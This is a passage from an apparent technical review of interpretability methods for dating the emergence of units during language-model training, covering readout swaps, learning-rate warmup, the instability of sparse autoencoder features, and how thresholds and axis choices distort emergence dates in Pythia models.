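An intervention is needed to show that the later unit uses the earlier one. The simplest is to remove the earlier unit from the trained model, but backup units can hide the effect. In Singh and colleagues' network, the strongest induction head could do most of the task alone, with accuracy still at 98 percent when it was the only head in its layer. Yet removing it lowered accuracy by just 1 percentage point, because the other heads could almost completely replace it.

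Suppressing a unit throughout training, as in the BERT experiments on syntactic attention, tests whether an ability that appears later can develop without it. Changing the data can show whether the order in which units emerge depends on how much each one lowers the loss.

All of these experiments need repeated runs, because the same data can lead to different algorithms. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to recognize correctly nested parentheses, using data on which counting opening and closing parentheses worked as well as checking the nesting. They then tested the models on new sequences for which the two rules give different answers, to see which rule each had learned. Of 100 models trained with different seeds and data orders, most counted, but some checked the nesting.

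Wang and Murfet then added sequences that both rules reject but that are almost correctly nested, and all 100 new models learned to count. Adding sequences with almost equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses instead led more models to check the nesting. Wang and Murfet had chosen these sequences to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but the sequences lowered the LLC of both solutions, especially the one that checks nesting.

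## How dates of emergence can mislead

When a unit seems to emerge depends on how it is measured as well as on the unit itself. In Pythia, induction heads should start to form around step 390 when measured by attention, but most crosscoder features for induction appear after step 10,000. Such gaps can come from the model's readout, the training schedule, the dictionary, or how a curve is drawn.

### The readout changes too

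Many studies date an ability by the first checkpoint that gives the right answer. That answer depends on the last hidden state and on the readout, and training changes both. If h is the hidden state and w is the readout row for a token, the token's score is h·w. Between two checkpoints it changes by

Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout, and the third from both changing together. Suppose h and w are single numbers, and h rises from 2 to 3 while w rises from 1 to 2, so the score rises from 2 to 6. The hidden state accounts for 1 of this increase, the readout for 2, and the combination for 1, but this split can't be worked out from the scores alone.

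In *Learning to Read Out*, He and colleagues separated the terms by combining the hidden state from one checkpoint with the readout from another, which they call a readout swap. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher probability than the correct "are". Combining the same hidden state with the readout from the end of training makes "are" more likely. Across 320 such prompts, the final readout raised accuracy from 80 to 92.5 percent.

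This gain is fragile. When He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible before the swap, accuracy fell to 56.6 percent, close to chance. The swap shows that the readout affects the answer, but the resulting accuracy is a poor estimate of how much usable information the hidden state contains.

The table compares probes, which do not depend on any readout, with the model's own choices on several kinds of sentence:

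| Model and prompt | Probe, step 512 | Own choice, step 512 | Own choice, step 2,000 | Own choice, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

For the first two kinds of sentence, the model's choices had already improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in this comparison, so the probe's lead spans a single interval and its exact length is unknown. For relative clauses, a gap between the probe and the model's choices remains at the end of training, while for reflexive pronouns the two improve together. Because the gap varies by sentence type, no fixed correction could convert the date when an ability appears in the model's output into the date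 when a probe detects it.

At step 512, even the best intermediate readout was still at chance on the simplest sentences. The hidden state itself still had to change, so a slow readout does not fully explain the delay.

### When the readout develops

To find when the readout itself developed, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to its weights instead of to activations. The crosscoder describes every token's row of weights at 32 checkpoints. They calculated six measures of change between neighboring checkpoints, such as how far the features' directions turn, and looked for the period when all six were high.

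In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, that window ran from step 512 to about step 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 percent of training. Twenty of the 21 dictionaries fitted to Pythia gave the same window. By measures that use no dictionary, the largest movement came slightly earlier, in the interval ending at step 256 or 512. In OLMo-2-7B, the best window was 1 to 3 percent of the way through the main training phase, but it was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

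The readout also starts to group words by meaning at about this time. WordNet, a database of English words, sorts them into broad categories such as nouns for animals. He and colleagues trained probes to recognize 35 of these categories from the readout rows of Pythia-160M. Median accuracy rose from chance at step 0 to 0.87 by the end of training, and all 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000. When they excluded from the test set any word with a variant in the training set, such as "Dog" when "dog" was in training, 34 categories were still decodable.

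"Semantic units" do not all appear at the same point in Pythia's training. The topic features that Sawmya and colleagues counted in Pythia-12B mostly appeared at step 5,000 or later. Both results concern meaning, but a readout row corresponds to one word, while a model must infer a topic from a whole passage.

Readout swaps on ordinary text suggest that the readout's delay varies too. He and colleagues tested Pythia-1B on Wikipedia articles in nine languages. Using the step-1,000 readout with hidden states from step 256 lowered the average loss by 1.5 nats but raised the loss on English by 0.73. Pythia's training text is mostly English, but English made up only 2.3 percent of this test text, so the average mostly reflects the other eight languages. The readout's rows for tokens that are rare in training may develop later, but the experiment cannot separate rarity from differences in script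 and tokenization.

### Changing only the readout's learning rate

The learning rate scales the size of each update to the weights. He and colleagues trained models of 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, with the same initial weights and the same order of text. Three of the runs differed only in the readout's learning rate:

| Readout's learning rate | Median step at which its features peak | Checkpoint after its fastest change | Final loss |
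|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of normal | 128 | 2,048 | 3.41 |
| Normal | 64 | 1,024 | 3.38 |
| Four times normal | 32 | 512 | 3.37 |

They also compared a probe with the model's output on a simple property, how common the next token is. The probe's early lead was largest with the slow readout and smallest with the fast one. This lead had disappeared by step 2,048 in the slowest run and by step 1,024 in the others.

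At step 128, the loss was 1.2 nats lower with the fast readout than with the normal one, but the final losses were nearly equal. Comparing only early checkpoints would therefore show a large advantage that mostly disappears by the end of training.

The intervention also changes the hidden states, because the gradient reaches them through the readout. It therefore shows that the readout's learning rate affects output dates, but not that the hidden states develop on the same schedule in every run. He et al. trained each model only once. The readout holds about 42 percent of the parameters at this size, but about 10 percent in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be weaker in larger models.

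### The learning-rate warmup

Pythia's learning rate starts at zero and rises in a straight line until step 1,430. This phase is called warmup, and many of the dates in studies of Pythia fall within it or close to it:

| Event | Steps |
|---|---|
| Largest gains in WordNet categories, Pythia-160M | 128–1,000 |
| Predicted start of induction heads | About 390 |
| Reorganization of the readout | 512–1,600 |
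| Turning point at which emergent features start to grow | About 1,000 |
| Agreement accuracy rises from chance to over 90 percent, Pythia-1B | 64–2,000 |
| End of warmup | 1,430 |

These events may depend on one another, or they may coincide because the weights move slowly at first and faster later. A simple calculation shows how large the second effect could be. At step t of the warmup, the learning rate is t/1,430 of its peak, so the first t steps add up to

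t² / (2 × 1,430)

steps at the full rate. The first 512 steps are worth 92 full steps and the first 1,000 are worth 350. If the weights move roughly in proportion to the learning rate, they move almost three times as far between these two checkpoints as in all the steps before. A unit that grew steadily with the distance the weights had moved would still seem to take off between steps 512 and 1,000.

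In their fourth run, He and colleagues halved the warmup to 715 steps. The readout's features peaked at the same checkpoint as before, and the checkpoint of fastest change also stayed the same. They conclude that warmup length does not change this timing on their checkpoint schedule.

However, the test is not very sensitive. By the formula above, halving the warmup should make events happen earlier by a factor of √2, at about step 45 instead of 64 and about step 724 instead of 1,024. Most saved checkpoints are at powers of two, so shifts of this size could easily be missed. Multiplying the readout's learning rate by four should halve the step at which events happen, moving them one checkpoint earlier, which is what He and colleagues observed. Both results are therefore compatible with timing that depends on the sum of the learning rates so far.

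Other measurements did change with the shorter warmup. At step 1,024 the loss was 0.52 nats lower than in the normal run, and the probe's early lead over the output was smaller. He and colleagues did not measure agreement or middle-layer features in the shorter-warmup run. Warmup therefore remains a possible common cause of the dates in the table.

Public checkpoints from a fifth model may allow a better test. He and colleagues trained this model with a warmup of 5,720 steps but left it out of the comparison because training stopped before the warmup ended. The formula predicts that the readout's changes will come twice as late in this model, and the checkpoints could show whether they do.

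### Dictionaries that differ between fits

Suppose researchers fit one SAE to a model at training step 1,000 and another at step 2,000, and call a feature new if only the second SAE contains it. Many features would look new even if the model had not changed, because SAEs can learn different features when only their random starting values differ. Paulo and Belrose (2026) showed this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by fitting SAEs to the same model with the same data in the same order.

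They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. In Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features shared 42 percent of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30 percent. By the rule above, 58 percent of the Pythia features and 70 percent of the Llama features would count as having emerged, even though neither model had changed.

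The share of features without a counterpart falls only slowly as more SAEs are added. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in one still had no counterpart in any other. Some of these features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. So even if a feature has a sensible label, a second fit might not find it.

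The overlap depends on how researchers fit the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and more with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features. *Position* (2025) reports a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable design choices, but this is an average similarity between matched features, so it isn't directly comparable to the share of features that pass a similarity threshold.

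Also, even if an SAE lacks a feature, the model's activations may still contain the information. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that SAEs can recover the same subspace without recovering the same individual features, so comparing whole subspaces between checkpoints may be safer than matching features one by one.

SAE-Track avoids matching features by starting each SAE from the previous one, but this can itself create continuity. A feature may keep its index partly because a short round of training put no pressure on the SAE to replace it. Paulo and Belrose describe a related case, in which other researchers matched features between neighboring layers of Gemma 2. All the SAEs had the same random starting values, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped produce the matches.

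Xu and colleagues checked their method by tracking features backwards from the final checkpoint, but the SAEs inherit weights in that direction too. They accept that the earliest features can't be strictly tracked, partly because the activations of different tokens can merge during training. A useful control would run the tracking twice from different random starting values and count how many features have the same history in both runs.

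Crosscoders have a different problem, because they give each feature one set of activation strengths for all checkpoints. In Pythia-410M, the feature for "firm" was active on every use of the word at step 0 and mainly on companies by the end of training. A crosscoder could merge these two stages into one feature that fits neither exactly, or split them into two successive features, as may have happened with the features for repeated text in Pythia-160M.

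Minder and colleagues call a related error latent decoupling. A feature appears to belong to only one model because the crosscoder describes the same concept in the other model with a different combination of features. To detect such cases, they take the feature's strength f and direction d from the model that seems to have it, and find the multiple β that best fits the other model's activations h, by minimizing

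Σ ‖β f d − h‖²

If β is nearly as large in the second model as in the first, the feature is present in both. Researchers applied this test to a base model and its chat version. It would work less well on early checkpoints of Pythia, because feature directions change almost completely at around step 1,000, so researchers would have to fit a new direction at each checkpoint.

The choice of checkpoints and the strength of the sparsity penalty can also change the feature histories that a crosscoder produces. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24 percent of the readout features were strong early and then declined. When they fitted a new dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share fell to 0.02 percent. In Pythia-160M, increasing the sparsity penalty with the same dictionary size raised the share of features that persist throughout training from under 1 percent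 to 83 percent. The period of fastest overall change is much more reliable than the date of any one feature.

### Sudden and gradual versions of one curve

Suppose a unit's strength at step t is

s(t) = 1 − e^(−t/2000)

in a training run of 143,000 steps. It rises from 5 to 95 percent between steps 103 and 5,991. On an ordinary time axis, this takes up 4 percent of the width and looks like a jump. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to the end, the same rise takes up 34 percent and looks gradual. With checkpoints only every 10,000 steps, the strength would be 0 at the first and 0.99 at the second.

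Now suppose the model has to use the unit successfully ten times in a row to solve a task, and each use succeeds with probability s. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the general formula, in which a task of r steps has a success rate of s^r:

| Step | Strength s | Tasks solved, s¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
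| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

At step 2,000 the unit has nearly two thirds of its final strength, yet the model solves almost no tasks. The date of emergence then depends on the definition:

| Definition of the date | Step |
|---|---|
| Strength rises fastest, ordinary time axis | 0 |
| Strength passes 0.3 | 713 |
| Strength passes 0.5 | 1,386 |
| Strength rises fastest, logarithmic time axis | 2,000 |
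| Tasks solved rise fastest, ordinary time axis | 4,605 |
| Half of the tasks solved | 5,407 |

Logarithmic axes stretch early changes and compress late ones. A rise between steps 100,000 and 110,000 would take up 7 percent of an ordinary axis but less than 1 percent of a logarithmic one. Xu and colleagues plotted their progress measure on a logarithmic axis, so their conclusion that features form gradually depends partly on that choice. The measure can rise smoothly in their plots even when a feature forms within a small fraction of training.

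Thresholds also distort real measurements. Aoyama and colleagues found that the attention of induction heads improves slightly before the model's accuracy at completing repeated pairs. Accuracy does not change when the correct token rises from last place among 50,257 to second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing accuracy with a continuous score where possible. This removes the threshold, but the score still depends on the readout.

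The spacing of checkpoints can produce false dates too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) dates a capability in Pythia by the midpoint between the first checkpoint that gives the right answer and the one before it. Every capability that appears between steps 512 and 1,000 therefore gets the date 756. The paper finds the first successful checkpoint by binary search, which works reliably only if the model never loses the capability after gaining it.

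Unequal intervals between measurements can also make change look like it came in a burst. In three of He and colleagues' small models, the features' directions seemed to turn fastest late in training, but that measurement covered about 1,600 steps, while the previous one covered fewer than 450.

Averaging has the opposite effect of making sudden changes look gradual. If a hundred features each appear abruptly but at different times, their average strength rises smoothly. Determining whether units form suddenly therefore requires a separate curve for each unit, with enough checkpoints during the rise to show its shape.

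### The minimum evidence for a date

Take the claim that a unit for plural subjects appeared in Pythia-1B between steps 512 and 1,000. To support it, researchers would need at least the following:

1. **The same continuous measure at every checkpoint, including step 0.** In Pythia-6.9B, a probe for which of two people receives an object is already 92 percent accurate at step 0, so high accuracy later would not date anything.
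2. **A detection limit at step 512.** Researchers could add an artificial direction of known strength to the activations and find the weakest one that their method detects. Without this, absence may only mean that the unit was faint.
3. **A test of use at step 1,000.** Removing the unit should reduce the preference for plural verbs by more than removing a random direction does. If a probe succeeds earlier, the information and its use need separate dates.
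4. **A second fit and a second training run.** Fitting the probe or dictionary again to the same checkpoints shows how far the date varies with the instrument, and another run with a different seed shows how far it varies by chance.

Even then, the date is known only to within 488 steps. Researchers would have to retrain the model and save more checkpoints to narrow that interval or to call the change sudden. Pythia's training text is public in its original order, so they could do this for a small model first. A run with a different warmup would also show whether the unit appears after a certain number of steps or after the weights have moved a certain distance.
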